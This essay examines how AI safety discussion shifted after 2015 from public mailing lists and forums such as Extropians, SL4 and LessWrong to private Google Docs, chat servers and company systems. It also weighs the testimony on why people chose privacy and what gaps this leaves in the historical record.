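# Private channels in AI safety discussion since 2015 and the gaps they leave in the historical record

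## What is the archival gap, and what was the record like before 2015?

The archival gap in AI safety is the difference between what people in the field wrote and what a later researcher can find and read. *Timeline of AI safety* defines AI safety as the field focused on reducing risks from artificial intelligence. Much of its early literature dealt with the largest of those risks, that machines far more capable than people might escape human control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces that worry from scattered speculation in the twentieth century to the online communities and research centres of the 2000s.

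Those communities left a great deal of public text. From about 2015 much of the discussion moved to Slack workspaces, Discord servers, shared Google Docs, private email, companies' internal systems and social media, where a historian working from the open web will see less of it. This shift was only partly the end of a period in which the field did its thinking in public.

### The open venues

The Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, was the oldest of the main venues. Its members argued about cryonics, nanotechnology, Mars, politics and machine intelligence. They included the economist Robin Hanson; Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A second list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), dealt more narrowly with superintelligent AI and threats to human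 survival. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Blogs came next. Yudkowsky and Hanson were the principal writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality that started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed of LessWrong, a community blog with comments and voting. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the site drew more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak. Among organisations, MIRI kept a blog and opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in November 2014.

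For a historian, these are about as good as informal sources get. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message sent to SL4 on 15 June 2002, is an example. Its header gives the sender's name and the time to the second, and its signature gives Yudkowsky's job. It begins with the passage by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that Yudkowsky is answering, so a reader today can tell who was replying to whom and about what. Yudkowsky argues that the futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted only to predict the Singularity (the point at which smarter-than-human minds transform the world), not to steer it. He bases this partly on what Kurzweil had told him in person, so the message also records some spoken conversation, though only in Yudkowsky's version.

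LessWrong users often signed with pseudonyms, but a stable pseudonym still lets a reader follow one person's views over the years. Researchers can also use public posts to follow a writer from one forum to another. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* traces Dai from the Cypherpunks list in 1994 through the mailing lists Extropians, SL4 and everything-list to LessWrong. It mostly counts threads that Dai started and so misses some substantial replies, but researchers can still read those in the original threads.

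People also made copies. In 2013 MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book reproducing Hanson and Yudkowsky's long blog debate about how suddenly AI might advance. Dai put up mirrors (duplicate sites) of the Extropians and SL4 archives. In March 2026 an enthusiast working with the AI model Claude released a browsable version of the Extropians list, which arranges 256,000 messages from twenty years by thread and author. The enthusiast described it in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

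Most of the links in those old emails are dead, so the 2026 version gives each one a link to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. Dates can also be wrong. *Extropians By Subject*, an index page of 1,633 messages, dates the last one February 2036, presumably because someone's computer clock was off.

Such durability can harm the people who wrote the messages. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the Extropians archive for embarrassing material, and responded with *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), which repudiated a message he had sent 26 years earlier that contained a racial slur. He added that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been forgotten, since later writers had taken up the good ideas and made them more readable. That may be true for readers who want only the ideas, but the later versions are little help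 to someone who wants to know who had them first or which ones people tried and dropped.

### Private discussion before 2015

The Extropians list was private in its early years. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) credited the list with hundreds of discussions in which people proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. But subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions among themselves, and publishing them would have required permission from everyone involved, which Muehlhauser called "a nearly impossible task".

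In August 1996 someone asked whether a web archive of the former list existed. Tim Freeman (1996), a subscriber, replied in *History/archive of list* that none was likely to become public, because whoever put one up would need consent from "a ton of people" or take the blame from them. Freeman concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". Freeman saw two advantages to keeping the list private: members could be fairly confident that their words would not get back to an employer, and some of them believed that sending copyrighted material to a private list did not count as publishing it. Freeman doubted that either was the real reason for the privacy, and at least one person who knew the real reason had refused to share it.

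The two accounts disagree about when the private period ended. Muehlhauser put it at 1998. But Freeman, writing in the summer of 1996, pointed to a working web archive of the successor list, and Dai noticed in 2012 that the public archive contained posts from 1996 and 1997. Mid-1996 looks right, which means about five years of the field's earliest sustained online discussion are inaccessible.

Yudkowsky set up a more selective list in 1999 and circulated its charter with the announcement (Yudkowsky 1999, in *LIST*). Every subscriber needed approval, and members had to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential. They could not quote such a post or even discuss its ideas with friends, and Yudkowsky would remove anyone who publicised one. The main purpose was to keep discussion quality high, but the charter also mentioned people who wanted to discuss bright ideas without giving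 them away, and it welcomed any topic too sensitive for public discussion.

The best-documented case from the LessWrong years is a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, and people in AI safety cared about it because they expected advanced AI systems to be agents of that kind. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* makes it possible to measure how far the public record trailed behind the list:

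- In April 2010 the philosopher Gary Drescher sent the list a problem called "agent simulates predictor", about an agent able to simulate whoever is predicting its choice. Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011, thirteen months later.
- In 2011 Dai proposed UDT2 to the list. This was a revision of updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the best overall policy instead of judging each act as it comes. Slepnev described the idea publicly in September 2013, and Dai did so in January 2014.

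Slepnev's post credited Drescher and gave the month of the original proposal, so a historian can date that problem correctly from the public record alone. Rice dated UDT2 to 2011 because Dai mentioned the old email in passing on MIRI's forum in 2016. A historian relying on the dates of the two public descriptions would place the idea about two years too late.

The list's importance is also hard to judge, because readers outside it could not see the emails. In another history in the same series, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the list had quickly become home to some of the most advanced work in decision theory anywhere. A commenter begged Muehlhauser to stop saying so and called the claim "in many senses false".

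Some of the argument also took place in person. One person commenting on Muehlhauser's timeline recalled a workshop, held after a 2011 conference, to discuss the book that became *Superintelligence*, and wondered whether it would be rude to ask Bostrom for a draft. Burden and colleagues treat that book as the culmination of an era of the field, but outsiders could not yet read it when the workshop took place. Around 2013, by LessWrong's own account, many core members stopped posting there, partly because the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing.

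The early period's public archives are enormous, so the existence of private material doesn't make the period secretive. Nobody can say what share of the whole was private. But discussion was partly public and partly private both before and after 2015, and any comparison of the two periods has to account for that.

### Tomasik's case for talking in public

People were already arguing about where to hold these conversations. In July 2012 Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, published *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*, which gives six reasons in rough order of importance. Its epigraph is a remark by Yudkowsky that writing to one person takes as much time and energy as writing to thousands.

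Tomasik's first reason for holding conversations in public is that strangers can discover them. More than half of those who answered a question about how they had found Felicifia, a utilitarian forum, said they had stumbled on it through Google, and Tomasik thought such arrivals kept a community from becoming insular. A public thread is also easy to link to, so people don't have to explain the same thing again or ask the participants for permission to forward their words. Web search finds obscure details better than email search does. People the writer has never met can reply, and their comments may be the most useful, because the writer is least likely to have heard their ideas. Preservation for posterity is only fifth on the list. A public page lasts as long as its site stays up, and longer if the Internet Archive copies it. The last reason, which Tomasik called "5% serious", is that a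 future AI wanting to learn about ethics would read the whole internet. That prediction has held up fairly well, since companies now train language models on very large amounts of web text.

Tomasik limited the recommendation to "non-sensitive" discussions and conceded that some of his richest insights came from private messages and emails. He also noted a drawback to publishing anything, since people who read one piece are not reading another, perhaps better, one.

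Even a passionate advocate of openness ranked the historian's interest near the bottom and argued mainly from what a writer gains now: readers, links, search and replies. If that view was typical, the early archive was largely a by-product of people seeking those benefits. A private tool that gave a small group good search and quick replies could remove much of the everyday reason to post in public, and concern for posterity would probably not have been enough to keep people posting publicly.

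### Public, semi-private and private channels

The *public record* is what anyone can read now without an invitation, a membership or a court order. It includes posts on LessWrong, for example. A post leaves the public record when its author deletes it, unless a public copy remains.

A *semi-private channel* is a place that outsiders can join but that search engines and web archives do not normally capture. For example, a newcomer can follow a link to an open Discord server and read it, but a Google search will not normally find what people wrote there. Many members may think of such a server as public.

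A *private channel* is a place for written discussion that only invited people or employees can read, such as a company's Slack workspace. Yudkowsky's 1999 list and decision-theory-workshop are both private channels.

These classes describe who can read a message, not how long it lasts. A private email may survive in an inbox for thirty years, while a public website may disappear within two.

### Four conditions for reaching a historian

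Archivists use a broader term, *archival silence*, which the Society of American Archivists defines as a gap that results from the "unintentional or purposeful absence or distortion of documentation". The society's entry traces the idea to Michel-Rolph Trouillot's *Silencing the Past* (1995), which argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts for a narrative, and when they decide afterwards what was significant. Trouillot separated these moments because silences with different causes need different remedies.

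A message reaches a historian only if someone wrote it down, someone kept it, and the historian is allowed to open it and can find it.

The archival gap includes only what people wrote down. If someone at the 2011 workshop had raised an objection to Bostrom's draft and nobody had taken notes, the objection would, strictly speaking, fall outside the gap because no document ever existed. But when a group moves from email to meetings, historians still lose access to its arguments.

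Hal Finney, a regular on the early lists, once had a website at udassa.com, named after a theory about how observers should reason about their own existence. The Wayback Machine reached the address only after the domain was up for sale, so it kept no copy of the site. Finney had a summary of the theory on another site, but Rice could not tell whether the lost site had contained anything different.

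A complete set of the Extropians emails from before mid-1996 could still be on an old subscriber's disk, but the subscriber's promise to the other members would be an obstacle to publishing it. This kind of loss is reversible in principle, since people can change their minds and courts can order disclosure.

A record can be open to the public and still be hard to find. Richard Pearce-Moses's *A Glossary of Archival and Records Terminology* (2005) gives "access" separate senses for permission to use a record and the ability to locate it. Anyone could read the public part of the Extropians archive, but the site's robots.txt file instructed search engines not to crawl its pages, so none of the posts appeared in Google. Dai noticed this in 2012, copied the archive to a new address and began submitting it to Google for indexing.

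## When did the discussion move, and how strong is the evidence that it did?

The discussion moved over several years. LessWrong's leading writers dispersed around 2013, some to other public sites. By 2017 insiders were describing a shift from writing to talking in person, and by early 2019 a good deal of careful argument was taking place in invitation-only Google Docs. Since then chat servers have multiplied and AI companies have hired many safety researchers. But public writing has grown too, so it is hard to say how much the balance between private and public discussion has changed.

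### Scattering before 2017

LessWrong had passed its first peak by 2015. Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular author, started a blog, according to the entry *LessWrong* on the EA Forum (the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). These two departures moved the discussion, but anyone could still read the fan fiction and the blog.

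In 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), complained on LessWrong that the community no longer had a "single conversation". In a single conversation, people reply to one another, share concepts, build on arguments the group has already accepted, and either answer criticisms or take them into account. It helps a great deal if everyone can assume that the others have read the same posts. LessWrong used to supply those posts, but Salamon wrote that by 2016 five aspiring rationalists in a room could no longer assume they had all read them.

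Salamon also said that people were still producing good material, so the complaint was that it was scattered, not secret. Scattering still makes work for a historian, who has to discover that a post on one blog was a reply to a post on another.

### Arnold on the shift to conversation

In December 2017, Raymond Arnold described a more serious problem in *Writing Down Conversations*. Arnold, who posts as Raemon and helped build the relaunched LessWrong, had been talking with Oliver Habryka, the site's lead developer, about why the site mattered. Both had noticed that prominent thinkers who once wrote up their research on LessWrong had since joined organisations that paid them to think full time.

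The organisations had changed as well. Arnold thought MIRI, CFAR, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had gone from being young with nothing to lose to being older with reputations to protect. Their public tone had shifted from "earnestly sharing thoughts as they come up" to "carefully crafted PR statements". Many people had also moved to a few cities, where they talked to each other because it was easier than writing a blog post.

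Arnold thought people were underrating the drawbacks. Anyone outside the personal network struggled to keep up with what the group had worked out, and passing ideas on one conversation at a time was slow. It also held back the people in those conversations, because it is hard to build a complicated argument on ideas that nobody has written down or named. Arnold suspected that people didn't write things up because they felt they had to do it well, and recommended doing it quickly and roughly.

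The comments support part of this. One reader outside "the valley" was sure that people there generally knew things that never reached anyone else, and asked for an insider to volunteer a monthly report. Another said their group had tried recording its meetups but little came of the recordings, presumably because nobody transcribed them. A third commenter admitted to saving important topics for conversation in person. Another suggested a Slack channel where people could check whether a conversation was worth writing up, which would have moved more of the discussion out of public view.

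This is first-hand testimony from someone well placed to see the change, and at least one outsider felt its effects. But Arnold gave no figures and conceded that people who work on LessWrong might be biased about its importance. The post is also mostly about speech, which falls outside the archival gap. So Arnold's account helps explain why people wrote less in public, but doesn't show that they wrote more in private.

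### Dai on private Google Docs

In January 2019, Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why so much discussion was happening in private Google Docs. Authors had been inviting Dai to comment on draft articles about AI safety, and the drafts quickly attracted long discussions. They often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for technical research that LessWrong's developers had opened less than three months earlier. Some of the participants almost never posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

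Some of those comments only pointed out typos, but many were substantive. Much of that substance never became public, because the author disagreed with it or had no room for it.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) reports that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in nearly three years. That is an average of four or five comments per post, so ten times as many would be around 45 on a single draft. This is only a rough guide, because the average covers a longer and mostly later period than the one Dai was describing.

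Dai may also have counted only the comments visible on the Alignment Forum, in which case the real difference between private and public discussion was smaller than tenfold. Every Forum post appears on LessWrong as well, where the developers intended most of the discussion to happen, as the LessWrong team explained in *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* (2022).

But Dai could see only some of the drafts. In the same thread, Dai mentioned getting access to a couple of important ones, unpublished at the time, only after learning of them by accident and asking for an invitation. Presumably there were others Dai never heard of.

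A bigger limitation is that Dai described only one moment. The people who answered mostly pointed to privacy and the convenience of commenting on a particular line, but one added, surely correctly, that people were sending drafts to a few chosen critics before Google Docs existed. Dai's question is good evidence that a lot of written argument was private at the start of 2019, but much weaker evidence that more of it was private than in 2012, when some of the same people were using closed mailing lists.

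### Chat servers and local groups

The evidence for the present day is closer to a count. AISafety.com, a website that helps newcomers enter the field, keeps a directory called *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), which also covers online groups. The version of 30 March 2026 has 213 entries, and an entry can list several platforms.

| Platform | Entries that list it |
|---|---|
| Local (meets in person) | 150 |
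| Discord | 56 |
| Slack | 25 |
| Facebook | 16 |
| Telegram | 14 |
| WhatsApp | 14 |
| Public forum | 3 |
| Reddit | 3 |

Of the 213 entries, 120 list at least one of Discord, Slack, Facebook, Telegram and WhatsApp. The three public forums are LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. X isn't among the platforms, though people in the field use it heavily.

Only three entries are listed as invitation-only: the Slack for people on BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses, a Discord server called Cyborgism, and a now-inactive Slack for people who build up the field. Most of the rest are open to newcomers, at least in principle, so their chat servers are semi-private channels.

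This directory covers semi-private channels fairly well but includes almost none of the private ones, so it doesn't show that invitation-only channels are rare. People made it for newcomers looking for somewhere to join, and a research team's internal Slack has no reason to appear in it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has had an invitation-only Google group for technical AI safety, and research groups have their own Discord servers and Slack workspaces, which outsiders may have to ask about to find.

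The entries also don't measure how much anyone writes. LessWrong, which has millions of readers, counts as one entry, and so does a student club in Trieste. Another 82 entries list only a local group, with no online platform, and 18 carry the note "no website". When plex and a co-author announced an early version of the directory, a commenter offered a list of about 40 university groups and said that most had no public online presence. Some of these groups surely have a group chat, but much of their activity is probably spoken conversation.

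The directory doesn't show when the discussion moved either, because it doesn't give the year each group started. It does list nineteen groups as inactive, nine of them with a Discord server. One was for discussing shard theory, a proposal about how human values form.

### Inside the companies

The AI companies' internal systems are harder to see into than any of these. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. An estimate for 2025 put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them in technical research. Many of them work at nonprofits, but a good part of the best technical research now happens inside AI companies, where colleagues naturally discuss it on internal systems.

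Organisations also became less willing to publish. In 2018 MIRI made its research nondisclosed-by-default, so most results would stay internal unless MIRI decided to release them. OpenAI later stopped publishing details of its work. By about 2023, people on the EA Forum were asking whether independent safety research would become ineffective because outsiders no longer knew what insiders knew.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and sign with first names, tried to quantify that difference. Buck imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball showing everything Buck would know some number of months in the future. Buck judged the two about equally useful for learning things that would help AI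 go well when the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. Company staff whom Buck had asked gave similar answers.

The 2.5-month estimate may reassure a working researcher, but it assumes Buck's connections, frequent conversations with company staff and access to industry gossip. It also concerns how useful the information is, while a historian wants to know other things, such as who objected to a decision and what the reply was.

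Buck and Anders acknowledge that outsiders learn some things late or never. Employees know much more about how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and what the companies do about it. They can also better judge how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Outsiders have sometimes waited much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months.

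Buck and Anders think the insiders' advantage may shrink for a while, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. But they expect the leading company to become more opaque in the longer run, especially if its own AI systems speed up its research and it no longer needs to release a model to stay ahead.

More employees working on safety almost certainly means more internal writing about it. The companies don't publish message counts, though, so how much more is a guess.

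### Growth in public

As some discussion disappeared from view, other people worked to bring it back. The team now called Lightcone Infrastructure built the new version of LessWrong that launched in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. The team also built the Alignment Forum, which replaced MIRI's older forum. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the new site's beta to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) said a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start doing technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

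The Forum's developers later wrote that in 2017, learning the field from public materials was basically impossible or took more than 200 hours. By their account, newcomers had to talk directly with a few core researchers, mainly at MIRI or around Paul Christiano. They said 20 to 30 hours with the best posts was enough for many people by 2020. That year, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, judged that the Forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

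The developers repeated these claims while asking for donations, which is a reason for some caution. But they describe knowledge moving from private conversation into public text in the same years that Arnold and Dai were worrying about the opposite. Both could easily have happened, with researchers writing up settled ideas for newcomers while arguing about unsettled ones in private.

A much bigger wave of public writing came in 2022. In 2021, no main topic on LessWrong, including AI, accounted for more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while most other topics held steady, and for much of the time the front page was almost entirely about AI. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* links the jump to two alarming posts by Yudkowsky, the release of the AI models PaLM and DALL-E 2, and training programmes that were starting to produce full-time researchers.

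LessWrong's traffic was higher again in 2025, with 4.2 million users and 22 million page views. That is at least 60,000 views a day, about four times the roughly 15,000 it drew at its first peak. These figures measure reading. As for writing, there were 748 posts on all subjects in November 2025, by the site's own count.

November 2025 was an unusual month, however, because Lightcone had brought 41 writers to its Berkeley campus for Inkhaven, a residency where they had to publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts, and their posts averaged 50 points from readers' votes, against about 28 for everyone else's. Arnold had blamed the decline in writing on the move to a few cities, but these writers gathered in one of those cities and wrote more because the residency required it.

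Some of the other growth is junk. The volume of submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and much of the new material broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. In March 2026 LessWrong announced stricter automatic rejection of posts that its software flags as AI-written. Accepted posts are therefore a better measure of the public discussion than raw submissions.

Activity on the EA Forum, another public venue, was flat until the end of 2018, climbed to a peak in late 2022 and fell in the first half of 2023, although AI safety became the forum's most frequent topic in March of that year.

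### Volume and share

The AI safety field kept writing in public after 2015. The volume of that writing may have dipped in the middle of the 2010s, but it has clearly grown since 2018.

The public share of all written discussion can fall even while the volume of public writing rises. In an invented example, people wrote 100 public and 100 private messages in one month of 2015, and 1,000 public and 4,000 private messages in the same month of 2025. Public writing would have grown tenfold, while its share would have fallen from a half to a fifth.

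Public discussion can be counted with some effort, but nobody has counted private discussion, and it is hard to see who could, since no single person has access to all the workspaces, inboxes and shared documents. Anyone who did have access would still have to decide whether a corrected typo in a Google Doc counts the same as a 5,000-word post. The baseline for measuring any shift is also uncertain, because an unknown part of the discussion was already private before 2015.

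The remaining evidence is mostly testimony, and it comes disproportionately from people who cared about public forums. Salamon wanted a common forum back, Arnold helped to run one, and Dai preferred commenting in public. Someone content with a private Google Doc had little reason to write a public post about it, although one of the people who replied to Dai defended the practice at length. These witnesses were also describing the years from about 2013 to 2019. For later years, when companies and chat servers grew most, the evidence is a directory made for another purpose and one informed guess about what employees know.

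The public share of the discussion has probably fallen. Paid staff with internal systems have become a large part of the field, and semi-private chat servers now far outnumber public forums. But this evidence is indirect, and a decent sample of private messages could show the conclusion to be wrong.

More public posts would not fully make up for such a fall, because different people may be writing them. Some of the people Dai met in private drafts hardly ever posted in public. In 2022 one LessWrong reader complained that the site now had so much AI material that "in practice I read almost none of it". To this reader, many posts seemed to repeat familiar ideas without citing earlier work, and the reader was visiting less often as a result.

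## Why did people choose private channels?

People who preferred private channels mostly said that public discussion brought them too little useful criticism to justify the effort and risk. Some also feared that publishing their research would help someone build dangerous AI. Employees of AI companies often had little choice. Several people who preferred private channels explained their reasons in public, and others replied.

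### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky's account of the value of public feedback is useful because he started out believing in it. In December 2007, writing for GiveWell (2007), the charity evaluator he had co-founded, he called it "mind-blowing arrogance" for large foundations to keep their data and reasoning confidential. He thought deciding where to give was so hard that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside perspectives.

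Karnofsky later described the assumptions behind this attack. He had believed that useful knowledge is widely spread and nobody can predict who has it, so the best way to find the truth is to publish one's views in detail and invite everyone to respond. He had also believed that foundations risk little by doing so, because they don't answer to the public, and that those that kept quiet were probably avoiding embarrassment or copying the habits of companies and government agencies.

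Karnofsky spent nearly a decade acting on these beliefs, at GiveWell and then at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By September 2016 he was moving away from them. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) still listed sharing what the organisation was learning as a core value, but wrote that people had confused this with a related idea, "including in our own heads". Until then the organisation had published an in-depth account of most grants. According to a notice added to Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*, it would still do so for some grants, but no longer by default.

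Karnofsky gave his reasons in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017). He was most surprised by how little he gained from public discussion. He was "hard-pressed to think of cases" in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's views. The critics who did change its views were a small group of well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually came to know the staff. Other people's comments tended to be reasonable but familiar, or hard to understand. Karnofsky acknowledged that some of these outsiders might have been right, and that the failure to learn from them might be his own.

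He had also come to see greater risks in speaking publicly. A good reputation helped with hiring, keeping staff and reaching experts, but some people looked for sentences to quote in bad faith, and others would see only the quotation and never correct their first impression. Careless public argument could also damage relations with the most useful critics.

Karnofsky himself raised a less flattering explanation, which he thought was a smaller part of the truth. He had been desperate for information as an outsider, and he may have come to value public discussion less once he could usually get what he wanted by asking.

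Several readers replied that he was mostly counting the benefits to Open Philanthropy. One argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, it gains less from publishing while its readers gain more. Another said Open Philanthropy's public research had saved them months of duplicated work. A third doubted that personal networks could replace public research, since they leave out competent people who don't know whom to ask.

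A commenter in the same thread had received another foundation's write-ups of its grants, found them a "treasure trove", and asked for permission to post them. The foundation declined for reasons much like Karnofsky's and kept sharing them with a few like-minded funders. The write-ups stayed out of the public record even though they were finished and useful to strangers.

Other readers questioned the finding itself. If Karnofsky counted people as insiders once they had read the public blog, become interested and started writing to the staff, public comments would look useless almost by definition, even though the blog was what first interested them. Karnofsky accepted that this sometimes happened, but he thought it called only for "sharing enough thinking to get potentially helpful people interested", which is far less than explaining every decision and answering every criticism. That answer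 is reasonable for a grantmaker with limited time but less useful to historians, who want to know the reasons for particular decisions.

The most detailed criticism came from Vipul Naik, who compiles public data on donations. Naik objected that Karnofsky had tried one style of openness and drawn conclusions about openness in general. Naik also compared comment counts on eight posts from the two organisations' blogs. The four posts Naik considered vague averaged 4 comments each, and the four specific ones averaged about 16. This is weak evidence, because Naik picked the posts, and another reader thought that controversial or flawed posts attract more comments.

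Naik's stronger objection was that Karnofsky had given no example of actual harm. Karnofsky replied that public discussion had done the organisation little harm so far and that it was trying to avoid risks. He even believed that its careful public writing had helped its reputation overall. His case therefore depends on his recollection that the benefits had been small and his prediction that the harms would be larger. The recollection deserves some weight because it contradicted a view he had voiced loudly.

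Karnofsky kept publishing, but by his own account at least one other person, and usually more, looked over each piece before he posted it. He also showed it to the people it named and to at least some of those whose views it addressed. He had concluded that low-stakes brainstorming currently belonged in private, and he warned a commenter against judging people's attitude to it from what they say in public. Historians should therefore read each post as probably the product of a private exchange in which people objected to earlier wording.

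### MIRI's closed research

MIRI chose privacy both because it was worried about danger and because it was in a hurry. In November 2018 it announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which it would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, was the announcement's named author, though other staff wrote parts of it.

Soares described the research as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. MIRI hoped to develop similar concepts for alignment.

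Nobody can tell in advance what else a clearer concept will make possible. Soares compared MIRI's possible discoveries to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number, makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed up computers. If all of MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI would want to spread them widely. But they might turn out to be more like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Publishing such a discovery could help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. Since MIRI didn't know which sort it would find, Soares favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

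Soares also argued that researchers needed privacy to come up with ideas, not just to check them before publishing. MIRI's researchers knew that an insight might turn out to be dangerous, and many of them flinched away from insights whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. So MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". This let researchers decide later whether to share an idea, and they reported that they could think more freely and that their brainstorming ranged more widely.

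This is plausible, and a commenter who knew biosecurity recognised the problem from that field. But the evidence is reports from MIRI's own staff, including Soares, and MIRI described no comparison of the ideas from open and closed discussions. Some of the benefit that researchers felt in the closed retreats may also have come from being on a retreat. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) noted that small research retreats in general seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of their energy to novelty and a fixed end date.

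The 2018 announcement also gave reasons that had little to do with danger. Explaining unfinished ideas takes time, and Soares thought outsiders got little from them. He compared MIRI's work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could express it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced it to a few equations, and most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations.

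The comparison also supports sharing work publicly. Soares himself says that Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept all of it private until someone in his laboratory had distilled it, Maxwell could not have read it.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get feedback from visitors and raise money. He also said that researchers elsewhere would miss out on useful insights, and that keeping secrets would take work. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but thought the policy would still speed up MIRI's research.

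In practice there were exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. A commenter on his announcement said that a project should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it obviously should be.

For other work, there is almost no public record. The 2018 announcement mentioned in passing that Soares had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which was on MIRI's public research agenda, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". A commenter later noted that the paper had still not appeared. In such a case, a historian can learn that someone at MIRI believed they had a result, but not what it was.

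By December 2020, the main project the policy protected had "largely failed", in Soares's words. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research was still nondisclosed by default, and MIRI said its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

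No one can say whether openness would have produced a better result, but the policy was meant to speed up research, and slow progress was part of the reason for giving up. One expected drawback, difficulty raising money, didn't appear quickly. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. But about two-thirds of that money came from Open Philanthropy, so the total is weak evidence of how ordinary donors felt about paying for work they couldn't see.

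A later EA Forum post, *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, calls MIRI's secrecy understandable but says that for some areas "nobody really knows what they've tried and failed/succeeded at". Other researchers therefore had to take MIRI's pessimism on trust or risk repeating its mistakes. The post also suggests that some may have kept unusual ideas to themselves, because MIRI might already have tried them without writing up the failure.

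When MIRI announced the policy, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, calling the step useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. It has generated little data, because outsiders know that the research failed but don't know enough about it to work out what part the secrecy played.

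MIRI's leaders became more open about their general views after 2020, and in 2023 the organisation made policy and public communication its priorities. More recently, an employee responding to a potential donor's complaint said that MIRI's silence on other matters had less to do with danger than people assumed. MIRI didn't publish full lists of its outputs and spending because it wanted to be able to try many odd projects without justifying each one in detail or defending it afterwards, a wish that is common in organisations outside AI too.

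### Trust and tools

Most of the people who answered Wei Dai's 2019 question about Google Docs wanted a place where they could be wrong without much consequence, rather than a place to keep dangerous secrets.

Raymond Arnold gave the longest answer. He said that if someone makes a quick public remark that isn't fully defensible, some readers will miss the point and others will attack it to lower the writer's standing. The writer must then spend time on a side issue or say nothing and seem to be dodging. The criticism may look sensible to onlookers, although the writer has been through the same argument ten times before. In a private document, the author can choose people who want the same kind of conversation. Oliver Habryka added that a large audience usually makes a discussion less collaborative, because the least trusting pair of participants tends to set the level of trust for the whole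 conversation.

A user called Thrasymachus defended sharing drafts privately most fully. Thrasymachus argued that authors usually know who their best critics are, so an open invitation would probably lower the average quality of the comments. Sending someone a draft also implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, which authors don't owe to every commenter on a public post. And if the draft contains an embarrassing mistake, the author can fix it before it goes on record "for as long as there's an internet archive".

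Thrasymachus thought this was good for readers as well, because a small group improves the early version and the author then publishes something that strangers can rely on. The chosen critics may share the author's blind spots, so Thrasymachus suggested holding the remaining disagreements in public after publication. That would also help historians if the private critics repeated their objections there. Thrasymachus thought they could if they wanted to, but Arnold replied that in practice they don't.

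Private channels also took less effort. Lukas Gloor estimated that polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long, which often took away the motivation to comment at all. People who knew Gloor would understand that a speculative remark about what an AI might do was speculation, but in public Gloor would feel a strong urge to qualify it heavily.

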